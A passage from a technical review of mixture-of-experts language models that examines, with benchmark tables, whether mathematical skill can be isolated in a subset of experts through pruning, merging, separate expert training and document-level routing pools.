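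Suppose expert A always outputs 1 and expert B always outputs −1. For one token the gate values are 0.8 and 0.2, so the layer produces 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For another they are 0.2 and 0.8, so the layer produces −0.6. Merging the two experts with equal weight gives an expert that outputs 0 for both tokens, whatever gate values the router assigns.

More generally, let r be A's share of the two gate values, which varies from token to token, and let α be A's fixed share in the merged expert. If we treat the merged expert's output as a weighted average of the two original outputs, the squared error is the average over all tokens of

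(g_A + g_B)² · (r − α)² · ‖f_A − f_B‖²

This is zero only if the router always mixes the two experts in the same proportion or the experts do the same thing.

Deletion causes an error only on tokens for which the router would have picked the deleted expert, and that expert's gate value limits the error. Lasby and colleagues accept that neither deletion nor merging is always better. In the example, deleting B and giving its weight to A would produce 1 for both tokens, a larger overall error than merging causes. Their argument for deletion is strongest for layers with many small experts, where each gate value is small and the router's mixtures vary widely.

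They tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 107 billion parameters. Both have 128 routed experts per layer and run 8 of them. They chose the experts using a training set of mathematics problems for the mathematics tests and a code training set for the code tests. The mathematics score is the average of GSM8K and MATH-500, which has 500 problems from MATH, and the code score is also an average of two tests. HC-SMoE and M-SMoE are methods that merge experts.

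| Experts removed | Method | Qwen3: mathematics | Qwen3: code | GLM: mathematics | GLM: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.7 | 55.8 | 88.2 | 58.0 |
| 25% | REAP | 88.8 | 55.1 | 87.9 | 58.5 |
| 25% | Frequency | 88.8 | 55.3 | 87.0 | 55.0 |
| 25% | HC-SMoE | 84.9 | 50.5 | 87.5 | 55.0 |
| 25% | M-SMoE | 88.6 | 53.7 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| 50% | REAP | 85.7 | 54.1 | 85.7 | 51.5 |
| 50% | Frequency | 86.5 | 45.2 | 61.3 | 30.8 |
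| 50% | HC-SMoE | 72.8 | 36.4 | 70.0 | 41.9 |
| 50% | M-SMoE | 83.1 | 39.7 | 46.5 | 28.4 |

When a quarter of the experts are gone, most methods work about equally well on mathematics. When half are gone, REAP lowers scores by 3 points or less, while merging lowers them by 6 to 42. Earlier researchers had favored merging partly because they tested it on multiple-choice questions. On those questions, the merging method HC-SMoE still beats REAP by 54.2 to 50.3 when half of Qwen3's experts are gone.

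Although frequency failed on DeepSeek-R1, the half of Qwen3's experts that the router picks most often does, surprisingly, slightly better at mathematics than REAP's half. In GLM-4.5-Air, the most-used half does far worse. Lasby and colleagues ran each mathematics test on a single random seed, so the small difference in Qwen3 may mean nothing, but counting how often experts run works well enough for some models and fails badly for others. Kimi K2's average coding score fell from 63.1 to 5.6 with the most-used half of its experts, but only to 62.4 with REAP's half.

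These experiments are good evidence that half the experts can be enough for school and competition mathematics. They are weaker evidence on whether it matters that the experts were chosen for mathematics, because the comparison doesn't include a random half or a half chosen for another subject. In DeepSeek-R1, a half chosen for science kept most of the model's performance on mathematics.

Lasby and colleagues' best evidence on the calibration text comes from code. When they used C4 instead of code to choose experts, coding accuracy collapsed, and several of the pruned models wrote incoherent text and scored zero. Mixtral's performance on mathematics fell less with the same substitution. Qwen3 did somewhat worse when they combined the calibration texts for all tasks than when they used each task's text separately, though its performance fell less with REAP than with the other methods.

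### Small sparse and small dense models

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept the experts that the router picks most often in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and deleted the rest. In the small sparse models, the router still chose among the remaining experts, while in the small dense models all of them ran on every token. For comparison, they also kept all the experts and ran fewer per token. The last column is an average over seven sets of mostly elementary mathematics problems, including GSM8K.

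| Model | Experts kept | Run per token | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 (all) | 4 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| | 32 | 2 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
| | 24 | 4 | 49.6 | 64.5 |
| | 24 | 24 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| | 16 | 4 | 20.2 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 64 (all) | 6 | 82.6 | 79.7 |
| | 64 | 5 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
| | 48 | 6 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| | 48 | 48 | 48.6 | 68.4 |
| | 32 | 6 | 35.6 | 60.4 |
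| | 32 | 32 | 47.8 | 68.1 |

Removing the least-used quarter of gpt-oss-20b's experts lowered its GSM8K score by 28 points, while halving the number of experts it runs per token lowered the score by only 7. The model can apparently manage with two experts per token, as long as it can choose from all 32 over the course of a problem. He et al. conclude that rarely used experts hold knowledge the model needs, and that this knowledge is spread across many of them.

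That may be true of gpt-oss-20b, but the result could also come from a poor ranking of the experts. Ranking by frequency failed on DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5-Air, where a better score preserved nearly all the mathematical ability with the same number of experts. If it failed here too, the model's mathematical ability may depend on a few experts that the ranking missed, rather than on knowledge spread across all of them.

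The GSM8K figures for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite are also hard to believe. Running 5 experts instead of 6 lowered the score by 25 points, yet the score on MultiArith, another set of word problems, rose from 94.3 to 95.7. Chen and colleagues included the closely related DeepSeek-V2-Lite among the nine models that lost so little on average when they ran about two thirds of the usual experts. Perhaps the complete model was tested under different conditions. Deleting a quarter of the experts lowers the GSM8K score by 34 points compared with the complete model, but by only about 9 compared with the five-expert run.

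The small dense models don't behave consistently. A model that keeps half of DeepSeek-Coder's experts does better running all of them than running 6. One that keeps three quarters of gpt-oss-20b's experts has a lower average running all of them than running 4. Neither conversion produced a mathematics model as good as the original.

### Replacing the less important experts

A gentler approach is to replace experts with something smaller and then train the model on the task. Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *LightMoE*, did this as follows:

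1. They ran about 131,000 tokens of training text for the task through the model and calculated each expert's share of the gating score in its layer.
2. They selected the experts with the lowest shares for replacement, taking more of them from the early layers than from the late ones.
3. They put similar experts into groups and averaged the weights within each group to make a shared base. Each expert also got its own adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is a small correction to the base.
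4. During training, they gradually faded out the original weights until only the base and the adapters remained.

The selection also indicates how concentrated mathematics is in OLMoE's experts. To halve the model's expert parameters, Hao and colleagues had to replace about 38 of the 64 experts in an average layer. If the router treated all experts alike, those 38 would receive 59% of the gating score, but on mathematics text they received about 27%. The corresponding figures were 24% for code, 38% for commonsense reasoning and 9% for translation from Cherokee. OLMoE therefore concentrates mathematics in some experts much more than chance would, but far less than it concentrates a narrow task such as translating Cherokee.

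Hao and colleagues then trained the models on MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems with solutions, and tested them on GSM8K. In the table, LoRA refers to training adapters on the complete model without replacing anything. MC-SMoE is a merging method, and MoBE breaks the experts' weights down into shared components.

| Expert parameters removed | Method | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
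| None | No training | 49.3 | 3.0 |
| None | LoRA | 59.8 | 38.9 |
| 30% | LightMoE | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| 30% | MC-SMoE | 59.0 | 48.4 |
| 30% | MoBE | 52.9 | 54.3 |
| 50% | LightMoE | 56.1 | 32.8 |
| 50% | MC-SMoE | 50.1 | 42.2 |
| 50% | MoBE | 18.7 | 39.3 |

LightMoE keeps 94% of LoRA's score on OLMoE with half of the expert parameters. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it does worse than the other methods in the table and worse than LoRA on the complete model. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the low rank of LightMoE's adapters, which limits how complex a correction the adapters can make. They used rank 16 for LightMoE, 54 for LoRA and more than 80 for the others, so that every method had the same number of trainable parameters. They suggest that difficult mathematical reasoning needs a higher rank.

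This would explain why the score hardly changes between 30% and 50%, since the adapters would limit it at both sizes. But in OLMoE, raising the rank above 16 made the mathematics scores worse. The untrained model's score of 3.0 is also suspiciously low. DeepSeek's researchers measured 55.9 on GSM8K with DeepSeek-V2-Lite before they trained it on any task, and none of the trained models in the table reaches that. The two measurements may have used different versions of the model or different prompts. In either case, much of the training here may have gone into teaching the model to answer in the expected form, which would make this column a poor guide to where the model does mathematics.

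### Whether fine-tuning brings back lost skills

Training after pruning can make up for the loss of a modest number of experts. Lu and colleagues trained all the parameters of several versions of Mixtral on MetaMathQA:

| Experts kept per layer | Chosen with | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (all) | 81.35 | 34.86 |
| 7 | MATH | 81.20 | 34.40 |
| 6 | MATH | 79.53 | 33.58 |
| 6 | C4 | 79.53 | 32.48 |

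Before further training on mathematics, deleting two experts per layer lowered the GSM8K score by at least 7 points. After it, the pruned models were within 2 points of the complete model on GSM8K, whether Lu and colleagues had used mathematics or web text to choose which experts to delete. Part of the pruned models' improvement is new learning rather than recovery, because the complete model also improved by more than 20 points (although the tests before training included five worked examples in the prompt and the later ones didn't). With enough training on mathematics, the remaining experts seem able to make up for the missing ones, whichever ones were deleted.

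Halving the number of experts is harder to repair. One of the simpler methods that Hao and colleagues tried is close to deletion, because it replaces low-scoring experts with adapters alone, without a shared base. After 2,000 training steps, OLMoE solved 57.2% of GSM8K with 30% of its expert parameters removed and 49.5% with half removed. The complete model solved 59.8% with LoRA. Training for longer, or training all the parameters as Lu and colleagues did, might have closed the gap.

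Both studies trained the models on mathematics and then tested them on mathematics. It matters more whether a model that can do only mathematics would regain medicine or law after a little training on those subjects. Another experiment by Hao and colleagues, which bears on this indirectly, taught OLMoE to recognize the intent behind users' commands, a task on which it originally scored 9.8. After at most 500 training steps, it scored 74.2 with half of its expert parameters and 73.0 with all of them and LoRA. The smaller model did worse on Cherokee, scoring 13.5 compared with 29.2 for the full model.

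They chose the experts separately for each task, so a half chosen for mathematics might learn other tasks more slowly. Still, a model with half its expert parameters can learn at least one unfamiliar skill quickly. Even if pruning produced a model that failed at everything except mathematics, the model might not need much training to learn other tasks.

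## Training a model so that mathematics has its own experts

Pruning can only use the specialization that a model has already learned. Some researchers instead train models so that mathematics has its own experts. They either decide in advance which expert learns from mathematical text, or change the routing rules so that experts are more likely to specialize by subject. All of these models still use some parts for every subject, such as the attention layers, so mathematics may depend on more than the experts trained for it.

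### Turning separate models into experts

The most direct method is to train a mathematics model and then make it an expert in a larger one. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) at Meta did this with Llama-2 7B, a dense model:

1. They made three copies of the model and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. The mathematics copy's training text was 201 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages and arXiv papers.
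2. They combined the feedforward networks of the three copies and the original model, so that each layer had four experts.
3. They averaged the four models' attention weights, on the assumption that attention is less specialized than the feedforward networks.
4. They added routers that pick two experts per token, and trained the whole model on another 80 billion tokens from all the sources.

The table shows percentages of correct answers. TriviaQA tests general knowledge. Each layer of the upcycled models started with four identical copies of Llama-2's feedforward network for that layer.

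| Model | GSM8K | MATH | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 14.7 | 2.5 | 58.5 |
| Mathematics copy | 39.5 | 18.8 | 37.1 |
| Code copy | 12.0 | 4.0 | 29.9 |
| Merged model | 37.1 | 17.8 | 57.1 |
| Upcycled, same data | 37.3 | 18.9 | 49.2 |
| Upcycled, similar computation | 40.1 | 16.2 | 58.2 |
| Dense, same data | 26.7 | 9.9 | 55.3 |

The merged model is nearly as good at mathematics as the mathematics copy, and it keeps the general knowledge that the mathematics copy lost. But the upcycled models do at least as well at mathematics on average, so a model doesn't need a separately trained mathematics expert to reach these scores. The main benefit of training the copies separately was speed. Sukhbaatar and colleagues could train on 533 billion tokens with slightly less computation than the second upcycled model needed for 252 billion.

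### Where the merged model sends mathematics problems

The router doesn't always use the mathematics expert for mathematics. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that it relied more on this expert for the competition problems in MATH, but sent the grade-school word problems in GSM8K mostly to the code expert and the original Llama-2 expert. They suspect that these problems need common sense and simple arithmetic more than advanced mathematics.

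Load balancing may also have pushed mathematics toward other experts. The layer runs two of its four experts per token, so under perfect balance each expert would run on half of all tokens. Mathematics made up only about 30% of the text in the last training stage, and Wikipedia about 10%. Even if the Wikipedia expert ran on every Wikipedia token, four fifths of its tokens would have to come from other text.

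Turning off load balancing also failed to divide tasks cleanly by subject. The router then used the mathematics expert, which had started out as a mathematics model, heavily for every kind of task and almost stopped using the code expert. In a comparison with a shorter last training stage of 10 billion tokens, turning off load balancing raised the GSM8K score from 29.8 to 34.6 but lowered the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 27.4 to 19.5.

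The experts did retain their mathematical ability, however. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues also froze the experts during this stage and trained only the other parts, the model scored 34.8 on GSM8K. In another variant, they cut each of the four networks into four pieces and built every expert from one piece of each. The GSM8K score fell to 13.9, but some loss was inevitable because a layer that runs two such experts can use at most half of the mathematics network.

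None of these tests removes the mathematics expert from the finished model, so they don't measure how much the model depends on it. The router uses other experts for GSM8K, which suggests that a model with only the mathematics expert would do worse on word problems. It would still need the attention layers, which come from all four models.

### An expert that its owner can leave out

Removing an expert is one of the main purposes of *FlexOlmo*, in which Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) propose a way for organizations to contribute to a model without sharing their data:

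1. The developers train a dense public model with 7 billion parameters on web text and give a copy to each data owner.
2. Each owner duplicates the feedforward networks, which makes a model with two experts per layer. The owner freezes the public expert and the attention layers, then trains the new expert on private data.
3. The owner also trains the new expert's part of the router. A router is just one list of weights per expert, so this part can later go into a larger router.
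4. The developers put all the experts and their lists of weights into one model. They can add a short stage of router training on public text that resembles the private data.

Training the new expert next to a frozen public one teaches it to work with the public model. Every owner starts from the same public model, so the experts should also work with each other, even though nobody trained them together.

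Shi and colleagues tested this with a public expert and seven others, including one for mathematics, and used four of the eight for each token. They compared the resulting model with the public model and with a dense model they had trained further on the mathematics data alone. The mathematics score is the average of GSM8K and MATH, and language models graded the news and poems.

| Test | Public model | Mathematics model | Merged model |
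|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| MMLU | 55.9 | 50.6 | 60.4 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 42.6 | 80.7 |
| Poem writing | 47.8 | 28.0 | 62.2 |

Adding the experts raised the mathematics score by 40 points and did not harm the model's writing as training the whole model on mathematics did. The merged model scored higher on mathematics, at 52.1, without the extra router training.

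The merged model has six other new experts besides the mathematics one, so comparing it with the public model doesn't quite isolate the mathematics expert's effect. The other six probably don't account for much of the gain. Shi and colleagues also trained a separate model on each of the other six datasets, and the best of these at mathematics, the one for educational text, scored only 13.6. When they removed the news expert from the merged model, news writing got worse and unrelated tasks hardly changed. Removing the mathematics expert might have a similar effect on mathematics, but the news test can't establish that, especially since the mathematics model is also much better at code than the public one.

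The mathematics expert still depends on the shared parts of the model. The router often picks the public expert alongside it, which Shi and colleagues attribute to training the two together. When they left out this coordinated training in a smaller model with four experts, the mathematics score fell from about 51 to 19.3. A mathematics-only version would therefore probably have to keep the public expert and the attention layers. Based on the published sizes, it would have about 11 billion parameters, compared with 37 billion in the full model.

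To measure the effect of keeping the data separate, Shi and colleagues trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model on all the data at once. With the same amount of computation as the four-expert FlexOlmo model, it scored slightly lower on mathematics (49.4 compared with 50.7) and lower on average across all tests. With twice the computation, which let it use as much data as FlexOlmo, it scored 53.4 on mathematics and averaged 51.5, compared with FlexOlmo's 47.8. So keeping the data separate lowers scores by a few points if computation is plentiful. It also increases the computation needed to run the model, since a version with three active experts needs about 2.5 times as much per token as a dense 7-billion-parameter model.

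If an owner withdraws the mathematics expert, the model loses everything it learned from that owner's data. It may still have some mathematical ability, which its public part learned from other text. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies the same idea to a finished chat model, adding experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. That model's original training data included mathematical web pages, so leaving out the mathematics expert would return it to its earlier level of mathematical ability.

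### Separating subjects during fine-tuning

Developers can also start with an existing mixture-of-experts model and let each subject change only some of its experts. Wang, Chen and colleagues at DeepSeek did this for one task at a time. In *Dynamic Expert Specialization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) train on six domains at once:

1. They count how often each expert runs on text from each domain.
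2. They assign an expert to a domain if it runs at least 60% as often as the domain's busiest expert.
3. When they train on a batch of mathematics, they update only the experts assigned to mathematics.
4. If two domains share an expert, they duplicate it, so that each domain can train its own copy.

They also replace the router with a small neural network. They first train it to imitate the old router, then gradually let it adapt to the new tasks. In the last 30% of training, they freeze it and train only the selected experts.

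The starting model has the same scores as DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 19.6 on MATH and 55.9 on GSM8K. After training on all six domains with the separated updates, it scored 24.1 and 65.8, and its average on seven general tests stayed at 62.4. Training all the parameters on the same mixture gave 22.0 and 63.0, and lowered the general average to 55.5.

The separation therefore seems to protect both the new skills and the old ones, but it applies only to what the experts learn during fine-tuning. A duplicated expert starts with everything the original had learned about both domains, and the model can still use all its other experts for mathematics.

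### Why balancing each text separately works against subjects

The methods so far require someone to label the training text by subject. Experts could also come to specialize in different subjects without labels, but load balancing over only a few sequences at a time can prevent this.

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs one per token, and a batch contains a mathematics paper and a novel of the same length. The router spreads the paper evenly over experts 1 and 2, and the novel evenly over experts 3 and 4. Suppose also that the router's average probabilities match these shares. Each expert then has a quarter of the batch, so the penalty for the whole batch is

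4 × (4 × ¼ × ¼) = 1

which is the value for a perfectly even load. For the paper alone, though, the shares are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the penalty is

4 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2

The penalty is also 2 for the novel. If the training system calculates the penalty separately for each text, the penalty can reach 1 only if the model spreads both texts over all four experts, which produces the mixing of subjects that Lasy and colleagues describe. Dividing tokens among the experts by type can satisfy both versions of the penalty, because most texts contain commas, verbs and nouns in roughly similar proportions.

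Balancing over more text requires little extra communication between processors. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) describe the version that they and the developers of Qwen3 use, in which processors share only their counts of the tokens sent to each expert. Each processor still uses its own average probabilities. In the example, the shared counts give every expert a quarter of the tokens. The probabilities for each text add up to one, so the penalty is 4 × ¼ × 1 = 1 for both the paper and the novel, even though they use different experts.

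This removes the pressure against subject experts without encouraging them. Even with the clearer specialization that Qiu and colleagues found, a model may not work with only the experts for one domain.

### A router without a fixed number of experts

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *ReMoE*, changed the router itself. Their concern was that top-k routing is abrupt. If two experts have gate values of 0.51 and 0.49 and the layer runs only one, a tiny change in the router's weights can replace the first expert with the second, and the layer's output jumps. They used this rule instead:

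G(x) = ReLU(x · W_g)

ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An expert runs if its logit is positive, and the logit is also its gate value. An expert whose logit has just become positive therefore has a gate value close to zero and hardly affects the output, so small changes in the router have small effects.

Under this rule, the number of active experts can vary from token to token. To keep the average near a target, Wang, Zhu and Chen added a penalty on the gate values. After each training step, they strengthened the penalty if too many experts had run and weakened it if too few had. The penalty was higher for experts that ran on more tokens, which also spread tokens more evenly across the experts.

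One small model was trained on The Pile with 8 experts per layer and a target of one active expert per token. In layer 5, expert 6 received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. An even spread would give each expert 12.5%. In a similar model with top-k routing, most experts received roughly equal shares of every kind of text.

This difference is large for a model with so few experts, but it isn't good evidence of a mathematics expert. Wang, Zhu and Chen point out that all three sources contain a lot of structured, non-natural language such as LaTeX and Python. The tokens that almost always went to expert 6 include "variable", "env", "size" and "begin". Expert 6 also receives much of the code and much of the science, so removing it would probably harm both. It resembles expert 21 in OpenMoE, which also looked mathematical because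 of tokens that mathematics shares with code.

The change didn't reduce the model's general quality. The loss was 1.921, compared with 1.936 for top-k routing, and average accuracy on seven tests rose from 39.5% to 40.0%. None of those tests measures mathematics. Wang, Zhu and Chen suggest that the greater specialization should make their models easier to prune, but they leave this to future work.

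### Giving each document a limited pool of experts

Wang, Bhagia and Min criticize methods that promote diverse or interpretable experts, including Monet (2025) and the additional losses in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025), because these methods don't ensure that a subset of the experts can do a task alone. A layer could have one expert for closing brackets, another for numbers and a third for conjunctions, with no overlap between them, and a proof would still need all three.

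Wang, Bhagia and Min trained for this directly. They assumed that all the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject, and made each document use a limited pool of experts:

1. For each document, average the router's probabilities over all the tokens.
2. Put the d experts with the highest averages in the document's pool.
3. Set the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescale the rest.
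4. Let each token choose its experts from the pool as usual.

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs one per token. If d = 2 and the average probabilities for a document are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the pool contains experts 1 and 2. A token with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 would normally go to expert 3. With the pool, its probabilities become 0.33 for expert 1 and 0.67 for expert 2, so it goes to expert 2. Over many documents, expert 2 has to learn to handle every kind of token, including commas, that occurs in the subjects it is used for.

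The rule needs no subject labels, but it does need load balancing over many documents, because balancing over only a few documents pushes each document's tokens toward more experts while the pool restricts them to fewer. Training became unstable when the load was balanced over only a few documents.

The size of the pool also matters. The researchers tested this on models trained on only 130 billion tokens. A model trained with a fixed pool of 32 experts scored 36.6% on MMLU when they kept 32 of its experts, but only 33.6% when they kept all 128. A model trained with a random pool size for each document scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128.

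### Mathematics with an eighth of the experts

The main EMO model has 127 routed experts and one shared expert in each layer, and runs 8 of these 128 for each token. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on a trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final stage. They also trained a standard model for comparison, and a third model that used document pools only in the final stage.

To choose experts for a task, they ran a few example problems through the model and kept the experts with the highest average routing probabilities. These are the results on GSM8K, before and after fine-tuning:

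| Experts kept per layer | EMO | EMO, fine-tuned | Pools in final stage only | Same, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 12.0 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 27.2 |
| 64 | 11.0 | 27.1 | 12.8 | 27.7 |
| 32 | 11.7 | 27.5 | 11.3 | 26.8 |
| 16 | 12.2 | 28.3 | 9.9 | 25.3 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 23.3 | 7.3 | 22.6 |

EMO solves as many problems with 16 experts per layer as with 128. The smaller version has about 2 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, by a rough calculation from the published sizes. With 8 experts, every token has to use the same ones, and the score falls by almost half. However, all the scores are low, and nobody has shown that the method works for a model that can solve competition problems.

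For MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the researchers chose experts separately for each subject. EMO lost about 1 point with only a quarter of its experts and about 3 with an eighth, while the standard model lost about 10 and 15. The standard model apparently also balanced its load over many documents, so doing that alone doesn't seem to make small groups of experts usable.

Wang, Bhagia and Min also tried selecting the standard model's experts with EASY-EP, the method that Dong and colleagues used on DeepSeek-R1. This helped when they kept many experts, but performance still fell sharply as they kept fewer. They conclude that a model has to learn this kind of modularity during training. That is hard to reconcile with the DeepSeek-R1 result, where the model kept most of its ability in contest mathematics with a quarter of its experts, or 64 per layer. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger and still had many experts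 left, so the conclusion may apply mainly to smaller models.

The third model used pools for only about 5% of its training, yet with 32 experts it did almost as well on GSM8K as EMO. It did clearly worse only with 16 experts, and its small advantage with 64 and 128 may be due to chance. If early routing choices were as permanent as Xue and colleagues suggest, a change this late should have had little effect. Developers may therefore be able to make an existing model's mathematics easier to separate without training it from scratch.

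The separation seems to reduce EMO's quality only a little. The full EMO model scored 12.0 on GSM8K and the standard model 13.9. EMO was also slightly behind on three of the four other sets of tests and slightly ahead on MMLU. The researchers describe the two models as equal, which is roughly true overall. But EMO was also a point behind on GSM8K in an earlier comparison with less training, so the separation may make it slightly worse at mathematics.

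### What the mathematics subset still shares

A subset of EMO's experts still uses all the attention layers and the shared expert. But the shared expert doesn't explain why small subsets work. In the test models with pools of 32, subsets of 8 to 64 experts scored slightly higher on MMLU without a shared expert than with one. The shared expert helped mainly when the researchers kept the full set. They didn't make the same comparison for the attention layers, which every subset needs.

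EMO's routed experts appear to divide text by subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by their routing probabilities. EMO's groups matched subjects such as health, politics, and film and music reviews, while the standard model's matched categories such as prepositions and definite articles. Tokens from one document usually fell in the same group in EMO. The sets of experts used for different subjects were also much more distinct in EMO than in the standard model, especially in the later layers. The early layers showed little division by subject in either model.

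It is still unclear how specific the 16 experts are to mathematics. The performance of random subsets quickly fell to chance, but experts chosen for physics or economics would be a better comparison, since half of DeepSeek-R1's experts, chosen for science, could do most of its mathematics. There is some indirect evidence that EMO's subsets are specialized. On particular subjects, small subsets did as well as models of the same size trained from scratch, or better, but they did worse on MMLU's miscellaneous questions, which don't belong to one subject.

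Wang, Bhagia and Min also tested whether developers could improve one part of EMO separately. They fine-tuned a subset of 32 experts and put it back into the full model in place of the original 32. The full model improved, but it didn't do as well as the fine-tuned subset alone, possibly because the router could again send tokens to the other 96 experts, which hadn't been fine-tuned.
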